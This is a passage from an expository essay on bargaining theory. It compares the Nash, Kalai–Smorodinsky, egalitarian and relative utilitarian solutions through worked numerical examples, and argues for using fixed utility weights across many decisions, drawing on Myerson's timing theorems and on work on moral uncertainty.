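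The Nash solution can still be very far from the utilitarian outcome. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) considers a feasible set with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, ε) and (0, 1), where ε is small. If ε is 0.01, the utilitarian solution is (1, 0.01), the Nash solution is about (0.505, 0.500), and the egalitarian solution is about (0.503, 0.503). The half-and-half rule also chooses the egalitarian outcome, so the Nash solution is only very slightly closer to the utilitarian outcome than the rule's choice is.

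Rachmilevitch (2023), in *The Nash bargaining solution*, later used a different midpoint and reached a more qualified conclusion. When two people divide a pie, the Nash solution makes the ratio of marginal utility to utility the same for both. If that ratio is below 1, the outcome is on the utilitarian side of the new midpoint, and if it is above 1, on the egalitarian side. With utilities xᵃ and yᵇ for shares x and y of the pie, the ratio is a + b. Awkwardly, the result depends on the unit used to measure the pie. If a + b is 1.5, the Nash solution is on the egalitarian side when we measure shares in whole pies. If we measure them in eighths, marginal utility is an eighth as large and the ratio is about 0.19, so the same division is on the utilitarian side.

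With three people, the Nash solution may not lie between the utilitarian and egalitarian solutions. Suppose the whole pie is worth 10 to Ann, 5 to Bob and 1 to Carol, and smaller shares are worth proportionally less. The utilitarian solution gives Ann the whole pie because she values it most. The egalitarian solution gives each person a utility of about 0.77, and most of the pie goes to Carol because she values it least. The Nash solution gives each person a third of the pie, which is worth 1.67 to Bob, more than he gets under either of the other solutions. Rachmilevitch shows that the same thing happens if the utilities curve slightly.

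Shapley's weights still exist for any number of bargainers if smaller coalitions can't achieve anything on their own. On the scales those weights define, Nash's outcome is again the only one between the egalitarian and utilitarian outcomes. Since the Nash solution can fall outside that range on other scales, no scale-invariant solution for three or more people always stays within it.

### Weights that adapt over time

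In *Natural Justice* (2005) and earlier work, the game theorist Ken Binmore argues that the weights come from cultural evolution, which produced a shared standard that people use to compare utilities when judging whether a deal is fair. Matveenko quotes a passage in which Binmore reports psychological evidence that people find an outcome fair when each person's gain is proportional to that person's "social index", which is the reciprocal of their Rawlsian weight. Someone with three times another person's index should therefore gain three times as much.

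The indices change slowly, so people still use the old ones when a new problem arises, and the fairness norm can lead to a different outcome from open bargaining. If the problem persists, the indices adapt to the parties' bargaining positions until the egalitarian, utilitarian and Nash outcomes are the same.

Suppose two people have faced set B for so long that their weights have settled at 3:1, and then their options change to set A. With the old weights, the Rawlsian rule gives (0.32, 0.95), although the set is symmetric and the Nash solution is (0.71, 0.71). As the weights adapt towards 1:1, the Rawlsian outcome approaches the Nash one, so the norm makes a difference only until the adjustment is complete. Binmore accepts that this process removes the norm's moral content, because people end up with what they would have got by bargaining without it. He defends the weights because they help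 people to coordinate quickly on new problems, which they can do without measuring anything moral in the long run. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) reports a related suggestion by André and colleagues, that moral principles are social contracts that evolved to maximize the Nash product.

In Matveenko's model, the parties try to shape the weights in their own favor. Before they know which bargains they will face, they use the media, gossip and political meetings to influence which weights the public will accept. The community, acting as an arbitrator, then chooses from the acceptable weights and applies the Rawlsian rule. A low weight helps a person under that rule because it makes them seem worse off, so everyone emphasizes how little they have and how much others have. Matveenko's example is the coverage of Russian president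 Dmitry Medvedev's finances in 2008 and 2009. One website emphasized that he had the largest apartment in the government, while the newspaper *Izvestia* emphasized that his salary was low by world standards. The model leads to the Nash solution with unequal bargaining powers, where a party's power includes its influence over public opinion.

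## Weights that depend only on each party's best possible result

The Nash weights are the reciprocals of the parties' final gains, so nobody can calculate them before finding the outcome. The relative utilitarian solution uses weights that the parties can work out in advance. It rescales each party's utility to be 0 at the disagreement point and 1 at that party's best possible result, adds the rescaled utilities and picks the outcome with the largest sum. If mᵢ is party i's utility at its best possible result, the rule for two people maximizes

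(u₁ − d₁)/(m₁ − d₁) + (u₂ − d₂)/(m₂ − d₂).

Party i's weight is 1/(mᵢ − dᵢ), where mᵢ is the party's best possible result and dᵢ is its fallback. If the fallbacks stay fixed, a change in the options affects the weights only if it changes some party's best possible result.

In sets A and B with the fallback at (0, 0), the weights are 1:1 and 3:1, and the outcomes match Nash's. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) gives an example where the outcomes differ, which we can read as dividing a pie. Person 1's utility is their share, and person 2's is their share raised to the power 2/5, so each extra bite adds less to person 2's utility than the one before.

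| Rule | Person 1's share | Utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 65% | (0.65, 0.65) |
| Nash | 71% | (0.71, 0.61) |
| Relative utilitarian | 78% | (0.78, 0.54) |

Each person can get at most 1, so on these scales the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is egalitarian and the relative utilitarian solution is utilitarian. The Nash solution lies between them, as it always does for two people.

Nothing in utility theory makes one person's best possible result equivalent to another's. Pivato (2007), in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, treats the equivalence as a moral stipulation and gives two arguments for the relative utilitarian rule. In the first, an arbitrator ranks bargaining rules, prefers rules that are better for everyone, and treats random mixtures of rules as expected-utility theory requires. If the arbitrator is also indifferent about which person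 should get all the gains in every bargain, no rule ranks above the relative utilitarian one. This indifference comes close to assuming the rescaling, since it equates one person's best possible results with another's.

In Pivato's second argument, people choose a rule for a long series of random bargains, with an equal chance of being in each role. For a certain class of random bargains, the relative utilitarian rule gives them the highest expected utility of any scale-invariant rule. Maximizing the unscaled sum of utilities gives them even higher expected utility, so the argument supports rescaling only for people who have already ruled out a common scale.

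### Expected utility within one bargain

Peitler derives the rule from the idea that a group should maximize expected utility within each bargain, although its utility function may change from one bargain to the next. The rule may accept several options as equally good. Two conditions then follow from expected utility, because a lottery's value is the average of the values of its prizes:

- An option that is among the best when lotteries are unavailable is still among the best when they become available.
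- If two options are both among the best, so is every lottery between them.

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions violate the first condition. Suppose the efficient options are (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), the parties can always accept less, and there are no lotteries. The Nash solution allows either efficient option, and the usual extension of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution selects (0.5, 0.5). With lotteries, both solutions select only (0.75, 0.75).

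Peitler adds efficiency, scale invariance and a weak form of symmetry, under which a group that accepts an outcome in a symmetric problem must also accept its mirror image. The final condition is contraction consistency, but only for removals that leave everyone's best possible result unchanged. The relative utilitarian solution is the only rule that meets all six conditions. For two people, the proof has four steps:

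1. Start with a symmetric set whose only efficient options are (1, x) and (x, 1), without lotteries. By symmetry, the group accepts both.
2. Introduce lotteries. The group still accepts both options, and it also accepts every lottery between them. These are exactly the points with the largest sum, 1 + x.
3. Take any convex set in which each person can get at most 1, such as set A. The largest sum in A is 1.41, so let x be 0.41. A then fits inside the set from step 2 and touches its sloping edge only at (0.71, 0.71). The best possible results are the same in both sets, so the group must choose that point in A.
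4. Rescale any other problem so that each person's best possible result is 1, and repeat.

Nash's proof also puts the feasible set inside a larger symmetric one, but his symmetry condition requires the two parties to get equal utilities in that larger set. Peitler's group cannot prefer the midpoint of the sloping edge to its ends, because the midpoint is a lottery between the ends, which are equally good. A product of utilities would rank the midpoint above both ends, whereas a sum ranks all three equally.

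Full contraction consistency would contradict the other conditions. In the triangle u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1, Peitler's group accepts every efficient division. If person 1 is then capped at 1/2, full contraction consistency would require the group to accept every efficient division that remains. But rescaling doubles person 1's weight, so only (1/2, 1/2) has the largest weighted sum. Peitler limits contraction consistency to let the weights depend on the options in this way.

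The two conditions on lotteries are weaker than independence. They make the group's indifference lines straight but allow them to fan out. Symmetry is needed to keep the lines from fanning out. To allow for unequal bargaining powers, Peitler drops symmetry and adds continuity and independence conditions. Each person's weight is then a fixed bargaining power divided by their best possible gain.

The rule can look unfair because, when two people divide a dollar and value money at a constant rate, it lets either of them have the whole dollar. Peitler replies that fairness means giving people equal consideration, and that the rule does this because it would accept giving the dollar to either person. On this view, people like coin tosses because they value a fair procedure, need to break a tie or distrust the arbitrator. A group can accommodate all three reasons without giving up expected utility.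 Peitler also cites the American Arbitration Association, which reports deciding "clearly in favor of one party in over 94.5% of the cases". That figure is weak support, since arbitrators often have to decide who is legally right rather than how to share a gain.

Breaking ties by lot doesn't remove all of the unfairness. In the earlier feasible set where the utilitarian solution is (1, 0.01), each person's best possible result is 1, so the relative utilitarian rule also chooses (1, 0.01), and there is no tie to break.

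An arbitrator can use the rule without knowing anyone's utilities, as long as the parties know each other's. In Peitler's procedure, each person proposes an option and states what fraction of each person's best possible result it is worth. If everyone makes the same proposal, the arbitrator carries it out. If there are two different proposals, the one whose fractions have the larger total goes to a vote, and those who opposed it vote first. Anyone who rejects it gets their favourite outcome with a probability equal to the fraction stated for them. If they don't get it, everyone gets the disagreement outcome.

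Suppose person 2 in the pie example proposes an equal split, worth 0.5 to person 1 and 0.76 to person 2, for a total of 1.26. To beat the relative utilitarian proposal, which totals 1.33, person 2 must exaggerate at least one of these numbers. If person 2 exaggerates person 1's number, person 1 gains by rejecting the split. If person 2 exaggerates only their own number, person 1 expects person 2 to reject the split later, and so rejects it first. Either way person 2 gets nothing, because person 1's favourite outcome is the whole pie.

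### An option that nobody chooses

A change in a party's best possible result can reverse the rule's choice even if the rule would never have chosen that result. Suppose the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the options are X = (1, 0.4), Y = (0.5, 1) and Z = (0, 2).

| Option | Rescaled sum with Z available | Rescaled sum without Z |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 + 0.4/2 = 1.2 | 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 |
| Y | 0.5 + 1/2 = 1.0 | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 |
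| Z | 0 + 2/2 = 1.0 | – |

The rule picks X from all three options but picks Y when Z is removed, even though X is still available. The rule therefore violates contraction consistency, as the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does.

The two rules react in opposite directions, however. The next table allows lotteries.

| Options | Relative utilitarian | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | (0.5, 1) | (0.67, 0.80) | (0.73, 0.73) |
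| X, Y and Z | (1, 0.4) | (0.63, 1.00) | (0.56, 1.11) |

Adding Z improves person 2's prospects, and person 2 gets more under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, but under the relative utilitarian solution their utility falls from 1 to 0.4. Person 2 would therefore benefit from hiding Z or making it impossible before the bargaining starts. Pivato points out that people could manipulate an unscaled sum by changing the units of the utilities they report. Rescaling prevents that, but it gives them a reason to conceal their best options.

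Peitler's defence is that rescaled utilities measure how well off people are relative to the best they could hope for, so a new best result changes how the group sees the other options. Peitler and Schlag borrow an example from Amartya Sen, in which a polite guest takes an apple if there are two in the basket but leaves the last one. The comparison is not very close, because the second apple changes what taking one means by leaving one for someone else, whereas Z changes nothing about X or Y. And if fairness depends on what people could hope for, we would expect person 2 to get more when their prospects improve, as happens under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

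Because the weights change with the set, two people who apply the rule after a fair coin decides between sets A and B do worse than if they had agreed beforehand on weights of 2:1. The same happens under the Nash solution. The rule gives those 2:1 weights if they apply it before the toss to the average of the two sets, where person 2's best possible result is 2. Peitler describes an axiomatization by Baris that requires this approach, in which an arbitrator plans for every possible set and judges the whole plan against the average set. The two people would have to commit to the plan, because the rule would give different weights after the toss.

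### Weights chosen outcome by outcome

The weaker form of contraction consistency that Nakamura studies allows many rules besides this one. He combines it with efficiency, scale invariance, equal treatment and continuity, but doesn't require the group to maximize expected utility. With the fallback at zero, let xᵢ be person i's utility divided by their best possible result. Every rule that meets the conditions picks the outcome with the highest value of

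max over c of [ min over w of c(w) × x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ ],

where the weights w₁ and w₂ are non-negative and add up to 1.

Nakamura interprets the formula as a planner consulting several experts. Each expert has a function c, which is lower for weights the expert finds more reasonable and infinite for weights the expert rules out. For each pair of weights w, the expert multiplies the weighted product by c(w), then reports the lowest result, a cautious judgement that favours equality. The planner is optimistic and accepts the highest report. The weights are geometric, and the selected pair can differ between outcomes.

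If there is one expert, who allows only equal weights, the rule is Nash's. If the one expert finds all weights equally reasonable, the lowest product puts all the weight on the person with the smaller xᵢ, which gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The relative utilitarian rule also belongs to the family. It requires many experts, each of whom allows only one pair of weights, because

x₁ + x₂ = max over w of (x₁/w₁)^w₁ × (x₂/w₂)^w₂.

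The maximum occurs when each person's weight equals their share of the rescaled total. A person who does well in an outcome therefore gets a high geometric weight when the planner evaluates that outcome. With Z available, X has rescaled utilities of (1, 0.2) and Y has (0.5, 0.5). Y wins by 0.5 to 0.2 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and by 0.5 to 0.45 under the Nash rule, but X wins by 0.6 to 0.5 under the relative utilitarian rule.

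One of Nakamura's further conditions excludes the relative utilitarian rule. Suppose two people each start with one unit of goods, and an arbitrator chooses a technology that multiplies their stocks every period. The options multiply the two stocks by 10 and 1, by 1 and 10, or by 6 and 6. The relative utilitarian rule divides each person's stock by the largest stock that person could have, then picks the option with the highest sum. After one period, the sum is 1.1 for the unequal options and 1.2 for the equal option. After two periods, the unequal options give one person 100 and the other 1, while the equal option gives each person 36, so the sums are 1.01 and 0.72. The relative utilitarian choice therefore depends on when the arbitrator measures the goods, while the Nash rule picks the equal option both times. When growth compounds like this, it is reasonable to ask that the date of measurement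 not matter.

### Rescaling over all possible options

A group can keep its weights fixed by rescaling utilities over every option that could ever arise, instead of only those currently available. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) does this, setting each person's worst possible option to 0 and best to 1. If A and B together contain every option that could arise, the weights are 3:1 in both. The group still chooses (0.71, 2.12) in B, but in A it chooses (0.95, 0.32). Person 2 gets less in A than if the weights depended on A alone, because the weights also reflect options available only in B.

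Dhillon and Mertens derive their rule by weakening the conditions in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow required that a group's ranking of two options depend only on how individuals rank those two. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) gives an example in which the rule violates this requirement. Three options are worth 1, 0 and 0 to one person and 1/3, 1 and 0 to another. The rule ranks the first option above the second because their totals are 4/3 and 1. If the second option were worth 1/2 to the first person, its total would be 3/2 and the rule would rank it above the first, even though both people would still rank the two options as before.

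Peitler and Schlag defend this sensitivity with an example about five kindergarten children. Four of them prefer x to y because they each get 1,001 toys under x and 1,000 under y. The fifth child dies under x and is cured under y. If the only information is how the children rank x and y, x wins by four votes to one. Comparing the extra toy with imaginary options in which one of the first four children dies shows how little the toy matters.

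Peitler and Schlag recommend rescaling over the available options for bargaining. For public policy, where governments make a series of yes-or-no decisions that should be consistent, they recommend rescaling over all possible options. In their example, a monopolist either charges students $20 and adults $35 or charges everyone $30. The single price reduces the students' total benefit from $10,000 to $2,500 and raises the adults' from $61,250 to $80,000. The adults gain more money than the students lose, but as a share of what each group would get if the product were free, the students' benefit falls from 25% to about 6%, while the adults' rises from 25% to about 33%. With equal numbers of students and adults, the rescaled sum favours separate prices. Rescaling over the two policies alone would give everyone 1 for the policy they prefer and 0 for the other, which is equivalent to a majority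 vote.

In this version, the weights depend on which options count as possible. In the earlier example, weights based on X, Y and Z favour X, while weights based on X and Y favour Y. Someone who can decide whether Z counts as possible can therefore decide the outcome. Peitler and Schlag warn that a planner free to choose the context could justify almost any decision, and they advise using one of their two versions rather than something in between.

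Rescaling is also unnecessary when the original units are meaningful. Peitler imagines two people bargaining over an item worth $100 to one and $50 to the other. Scale invariance would require the group to treat them as if both valued it at $50, although it seems reasonable to give the item to the person who would pay more. If the group drops scale invariance and adopts full contraction consistency, Peitler's other conditions lead to the unscaled sum, with the same weights in every bargain.

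## The case for one set of weights across all choices

Harsanyi derived fixed weights by requiring the group's preferences to satisfy independence, but a group that cares about fairness can reject that requirement. Another argument is harder to reject because it assumes nothing about the group's preferences and appeals only to the members' own interests. If the members bargain over each choice separately, they may all expect less than if they had bargained once over all the choices together.

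### Bargaining before a coin toss

Suppose a fair coin will decide whether two people face set A or set B, with the disagreement point at (0, 0) in both. They can wait for the coin to land and then apply the Nash solution to whichever set they face, or they can agree before the toss on a plan for what to do in each case. Every plan gives a pair of expected utilities, which is the average of a point in A and a point in B. These averages form a feasible set, so the two people can apply the Nash solution to plans.

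| When they bargain | Outcome in A | Outcome in B | Expected utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the toss | (0.707, 0.707) | (0.707, 2.121) | (0.707, 1.414) |
| Before the toss | (0.896, 0.444) | (0.558, 2.489) | (0.727, 1.467) |

Bargaining before the toss raises person 1's expected utility by about 2.8% and person 2's by about 3.7%. Both gain because the exchange rates between their utilities differ in A and B. At the outcomes of the separate bargains, a small sacrifice by one person in A gives the other the same amount, while in B each unit person 1 gives up yields three for person 2. Suppose person 2 gives up 0.02 in A and person 1 gives up 0.01 in B. Person 1 then gains about 0.02 in A, and person 2 gains about 0.03 in B. Each is ahead by about 0.01 over the two cases, or 0.005 in expectation. They can keep making such trades until the exchange rates in the two sets are equal.

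The gains are larger when luck can favour either person. Suppose the coin decides between B and its mirror image, in which person 1 instead of person 2 can get up to 3. Separate Nash bargains then give each person an expected 1.41, while equal weights in both sets give each of them 1.58, or 12% more. If the lucky person could get up to 10 instead of 3, the improvement would be 29%.

These plans work like mutual insurance, which is possible only before the coin lands. *Bargaining over risky assets* studies bargainers who lose nothing by waiting except the chance to insure each other. As they learn more about what their assets will pay, someone comes to reject some contracts that everyone would have accepted earlier, so they have a reason to agree early. The paper suggests that this may be a major drawback of delay in many real negotiations, such as wage talks that begin before the current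 contract expires.

### Why an efficient plan has one set of weights

The result holds for any number of situations and parties. Suppose situation s has probability pₛ and a convex feasible set Sₛ. A plan picks a point xₛ from each set, and the parties' expected utilities are X = Σ pₛxₛ. The set of achievable expected utilities is convex, because a mixture of two plans is also a plan.

If a plan is efficient, X lies on the frontier of this larger set. The supporting-line argument then gives weights λ for which no plan has a larger weighted sum than X. Write λ·x for the weighted sum of the utilities at x. Then

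λ·X = Σ pₛ(λ·xₛ).

Each term depends on what the plan does in a single situation. If another feasible point had a larger weighted sum than xₛ in a situation with a positive probability, the parties could increase the total by substituting that point and leaving the rest of the plan alone. But no plan has a larger total than X, so xₛ must maximize the weighted sum. An efficient plan therefore maximizes the same weighted sum in every situation. Conversely, if the weights are positive, any plan that does this is efficient.

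This gives a quick way to calculate the plan in the table. With weights of w : 1, the largest weighted sums in A and B lead to expected utilities of

U₁ = ½[w/√(w² + 1) + w/√(w² + 9)],

U₂ = ½[1/√(w² + 1) + 9/√(w² + 9)].

At the Nash solution the weights are the reciprocals of the gains, so w must equal U₂/U₁, which happens when w is about 2.02. The two people use weights of 2.02:1 whichever way the coin lands, instead of 1:1 in A and 3:1 in B.

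The proof assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to the situations, but it works for any probabilities above zero. So people who agree that A and B are both possible can conclude that using weights of 1:1 in one and 3:1 in the other is inefficient, even if they have no idea how likely each is. If beliefs differ, an efficient plan gives a person more relative weight in the situations that this person thought more likely than the others did.

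Separate bargains are jointly efficient when the same weights support all their outcomes. For Nash bargains on smooth frontiers, this requires the ratio of the two people's gains to be the same in every bargain. Kinks make this condition easier to meet, since several sets of weights support the outcome at a kink and only one of them has to be common to all the bargains.

### What this means for bargaining rules

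If people apply a rule separately to each set, its choices will always form an efficient plan only if the rule uses fixed weights. Set A has a round frontier, so only one ratio of weights supports each point on it, and the rule's choice in A determines a ratio. Suppose a coin flip decides between A and another set T. The two choices are efficient together only if the choice in T maximizes the weighted sum with the ratio from A. Since T could be any convex set, the rule must use that ratio for every convex set.

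A scale-invariant rule can't use the same weights in both sets unless it gives one person everything. Set B has the shape of set A with person 2's utilities tripled, so a scale-invariant rule that picks (a, b) in A must pick (a, 3b) in B. The supporting weights are then a : b in A and 3a : b in B, so person 1's relative weight triples unless a or b is zero. The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and relative utilitarian solutions are all scale-invariant, and people waste something when they apply any of them after the toss.

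The two people can still use a scale-invariant rule once, before the toss, to choose a whole plan. Measuring person 2's utility in different units multiplies that person's utilities in A and B by the same factor, so the Nash plan stays the same.

The weights cannot depend on the fallback either. Suppose the two people will certainly face set A, but a coin toss determines whether person 1's fallback is worth 0 or 0.4. If they bargain after the toss, the Nash outcomes are (0.707, 0.707) and (0.814, 0.581), which average (0.761, 0.644). Both would expect slightly more if they agreed before the toss on (0.763, 0.646) whatever the fallback. The options are the same in both cases, so letting the fallback change the outcome only adds risk that neither person wants.

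### Efficient according to whom?

Someone who prefers separate bargains could reply that each bargain was efficient when the parties made it. Once the coin has landed on A, no feasible outcome is better for both people than (0.707, 0.707). The plan looks better only to people who don't yet know the result, and it isn't obvious why better-informed people should follow the judgement of less-informed ones. On this view, the example doesn't reveal a mistake in the Nash solution, because whether a change is an improvement for everyone depends on what the bargainers know, and knowing more sometimes leaves them with fewer ways to help each other.

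The reply works best for a single toss. Suppose the two people know they will face A on Monday and B on Tuesday, and each person's total utility is the sum over the two days. Separate Nash bargains give them totals of (1.41, 2.83). Using weights of 2.02:1 on both days gives both of them more, (1.45, 2.93). They learn nothing between the two days, so a change in what they know can't explain the difference. The separate bargains do worse because the two people fail to trade a concession on one issue for a concession on the other.

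Long relationships are more like a series of tosses than a single one. A couple who expect hundreds of decisions, some resembling A and some resembling B, can be nearly sure that both will do better with fixed weights. In a rare, high-stakes decision, the person who loses the toss may never get anything back, and can reasonably ask why their prospects before the toss should still decide the matter. Even with repeated choices, one person has to concede first and trust the other to do the same later.

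A similar problem arises for ex ante prioritarianism, a view in ethics that gives extra weight to people whose expected utility is low. A simple version adds up the square roots of people's expected utilities. (Adding up logarithms instead of square roots gives the Nash ranking.) Suppose a group that accepts this version will face one of two choices, depending on a fair coin:

| Coin | Equal option | Unequal option |
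|---|---|---|
| Heads | (4, 4) | (9, 0) |
| Tails | (4, 4) | (0, 9) |

After the toss, the square roots add up to 4 for the equal option and 3 for the unequal one, so the group chooses the equal option however the coin lands. Before the toss, each person therefore expects 4. If the group were going to choose the unequal option instead, each would expect 4.5. The view gives priority to people's expectations, yet the choices it recommends, taken together, lower everyone's expectations.

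The group can avoid the loss by adopting the unequal plan before the toss and sticking to it, but then it has to choose (9, 0) after heads even though it ranks (4, 4) higher. A group that adds the utilities with equal weights avoids this conflict because it prefers a total of 9 to a total of 8 both before and after the toss. Someone who thinks the final distribution matters may still prefer to guarantee 4 to each person, but doing so overrides a plan both people would choose for themselves.

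### Myerson's two theorems

In the economics literature, the classic treatment of planning before or after uncertainty resolves is by Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*. It covers rules that choose a point from every convex feasible set in which people can always accept less utility. The two theorems are:

1. If a rule is Pareto optimal and satisfies a linearity condition, it is utilitarian.
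2. If a rule is Pareto optimal and contraction consistent and satisfies a concavity condition, it is either utilitarian or egalitarian.

Utilitarian rules here may use any fixed weights, equal or not. Pareto optimality here means weak Pareto optimality, which requires only that no other feasible outcome is better for everyone.

Both conditions compare planning with waiting. Suppose the parties will face set S with probability p and set T otherwise, and write F(S) for the outcome the rule picks in S. Linearity requires

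F(pS + (1 − p)T) = pF(S) + (1 − p)F(T),

where pS + (1 − p)T is the set of expected utilities that plans can give. The left side is what people expect if they apply the rule to whole plans, and the right side is what they expect if they wait. Linearity therefore makes the timing irrelevant, a property that Pivato calls "time independence". Concavity replaces the equals sign with "at least as large for each person". It allows planning to help people but never to harm any of them.

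The egalitarian rule satisfies concavity but not linearity. In the coin toss between A and B, if the two people wait for the result before applying the rule, each gets 0.71 in A and 0.95 in B, for an expected utility of 0.83. If they apply the rule to whole plans before the toss, each has an expected utility of 0.91. The chosen plan maximizes a weighted sum with weights of about 4.7:1, and its outcomes are far from equal in either set: (0.98, 0.21) in A and (0.84, 1.61) in B.

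The egalitarian rule satisfies concavity in general. If waiting gives each person e in one set and f in another, a plan can guarantee everyone the average of e and f, and the egalitarian plan gives everyone at least that much. So requiring only that nobody lose from planning ahead does not establish fixed weights. This test is weak, though, because a rule can pass it even when everyone loses by waiting. In this example, egalitarians who wait get about 9% less than they could have expected.

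Myerson's second theorem also implies that the Nash solution sometimes harms someone who plans ahead, because that solution is Pareto optimal and contraction consistent but neither utilitarian nor egalitarian. Suppose two people can divide one unit of utility in any way if a coin lands heads, but if it lands tails, their only efficient option gives 0.9 to person 1 and 0.1 to person 2.

| When they bargain | After heads | After tails | Expected utilities |
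|---|---|---|---|
| After the toss | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.7, 0.3) |
| Before the toss | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5) |

If the coin lands heads, a Nash bargain over plans compensates person 2 for the bad option they would have had after tails. Person 1 would rather wait and bargain after the toss. Neither approach wastes any utility in this example, because equal weights support every outcome in the table and the expected utilities add up to 1 in both rows. Bargaining early therefore has two effects. It lets people move to a common set of weights, which can help everyone, and it lets them share out good and bad luck, which can help one at the other's expense. Only the move to common weights is an argument for fixed weights.

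Linearity also restricts how a utilitarian rule breaks ties. *Linear and Utilitarian Choice Functions* (2022) completes Myerson's first theorem for two people by showing that the rules that satisfy it are exactly the utilitarian rules with an "egalitarian tie-breaking". For example, picking the midpoint of a tied stretch of the frontier works, because the average of two midpoints is the midpoint of the averaged stretch. Picking the tied point where utilities are most nearly equal can fail. After heads in the last example, every division is tied under equal weights, so picking the most equal one would give (0.5, 0.5) if the two people waited. Applied to whole plans, the same method would choose expected utilities of (0.5, 0.5), which requires (0.1, 0.9) after heads.

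The relative utilitarian rule satisfies a weaker form of linearity. *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency of the relative utilitarian* (2018), the work by Baris that Peitler discusses, replaces Nash's contraction consistency with this weaker form, keeps his other three conditions, and derives the relative utilitarian solution. Its weights are the same in any two sets where people's best possible gains are the same. In set A and the earlier pie problem, for example, the relative utilitarian weights are 1:1 in both, while the Nash weights are 1:1 in A and 0.85:1 in the pie problem.

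### Dividing up decisions

The number of issues that a bargain covers matters, as does its timing. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, found that the number of issues causes a problem when they used the Nash solution to advise a person who is unsure which moral theory is true. The bargainers are the theories, and each theory's bargaining power is the probability that the person assigns to it. The bargaining is only a metaphor, so nothing settles what would happen if the theories failed to agree. The modeller has to stipulate this disagreement point, such as the worst result for each theory among the efficient options.

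In their example, a woman called Jenny faces two unrelated decisions. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to support local homeless people. She gives equal probability to two theories. A total utilitarian theory slightly favours killing one over letting two die, but treats reducing extinction risk as much more important. A common-sense theory slightly favours helping the homeless, but treats not killing as much more important.

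| Jenny's choices | Total utilitarian theory | Common-sense theory |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny treats these as two separate problems, the Nash solution is to toss a coin for each, because the theories disagree about both and the strength of their preferences makes no difference in a choice between two options. All four combinations are then equally likely, and each theory gets an expected utility of 0. If she treats them as one problem, the Nash solution is to let two die and reduce the risk of extinction, which gives each theory an expected utility of 9.

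The difference comes from the weights. In the killing decision, switching options changes utility by 1 for the total utilitarian theory and by 19 for the common-sense theory, so only weights of 19:1 make a coin toss as good as either option. In the donation decision the stakes are reversed, so the weights are 1:19. If Jenny used any one ratio between these two extremes for both decisions, she would choose the combination worth (9, 9), even if she made the decisions years apart and never considered them together.

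This is a large practical advantage of fixed weights. In principle, Jenny could rescue the Nash approach by bargaining once over every decision she will ever make, but nobody can do that. She has to consider her decisions in small groups, and no particular grouping is the right one. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore want a theory whose advice stays the same across a wide variety of groupings, which they call "small-world consistency". The Nash approach violates this requirement, but its main rival, which maximizes the probability-weighted average of the theories' utilities, satisfies it if the theories agree that the issues are separable.

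The rival approach needs a way to compare the theories' utilities, and it loses its advantage if that comparison depends on the decision at hand. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss one method that rescales utilities over the available options, as the relative utilitarian rule does. If Jenny used it for each decision separately, she would be indifferent both times. She has to set the comparison over a wider range of decisions and then keep it fixed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that the bargaining approach is inferior to at least one version of its rival, although they say the comparison between the approaches is "not completely clear-cut".

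The Nash approach is attractive partly because it favours compromise. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a donor called James who can divide a fixed sum between fighting poverty and improving the lives of animals. The first cause is far more valuable under one of his moral theories, and the second is far more valuable under the other. Under both, the value of each cause is proportional to the money it gets. Many people in James's position want to split the sum. With fixed weights he would give it all to one cause, unless the causes tied exactly, whereas the Nash approach can justify a split. But people with fixed weights can compromise too if they have several decisions to make. Jenny does not split the difference on either issue, but she follows each theory on the issue where more is at stake according to that theory. James cannot compromise in this way because he has only one issue to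 decide.

### Which weights to fix

The argument from efficiency shows that for any wasteful set of separate bargains, some set of fixed weights, though not necessarily every set, would be better for everyone. The table compares three fixed ratios with separate Nash bargains when a fair coin decides between A and B.

| Weights | Expected utility, person 1 | Expected utility, person 2 |
|---|---|---|
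| Separate Nash bargains (1:1 in A, 3:1 in B) | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 1:1 in both | 0.51 | 1.78 |
| 2.02:1 in both | 0.73 | 1.47 |
| 3:1 in both | 0.83 | 1.22 |

Equal weights are efficient, but they leave person 1 much worse off than separate bargains do. Weights of 3:1, which come from rescaling utilities over every option in A and B, leave person 2 worse off than separate bargains do. Both people do better than under separate bargains only if the ratio is between about 1.88:1 and 2.21:1. If they treat separate bargains as their fallback and apply the Nash solution to their gains over that fallback, they settle on about 2.04:1.

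The two people's utilities have no common unit on which to base a ratio, but refusing to choose one doesn't solve their problem. If they make their choices efficiently, they will act as though they had a ratio, and if they don't, they will miss gains that both of them want. The ratio can be a term of their agreement, like the price in a contract, rather than a measure of whose happiness matters more. Two people who reject the axioms that lead Peitler and Schlag to rescaled utilities can bargain over the weights instead.

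The weights in such a bargain depend on what the two people expect to face. If B has a 10% chance, the Nash solution over plans sets the weights at about 1.19:1. If B has a 90% chance, it sets them at about 2.82:1. A mistaken forecast can leave one person worse off than separate bargains would, though the choices remain efficient. For example, if the two people fix weights of 2.82:1 because they expect B with a 90% chance, but its chance is really 50%, person 2's true expected utility is 1.26, compared with 1.41 from separate bargains.

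## The case for a group that keeps caring about fairness

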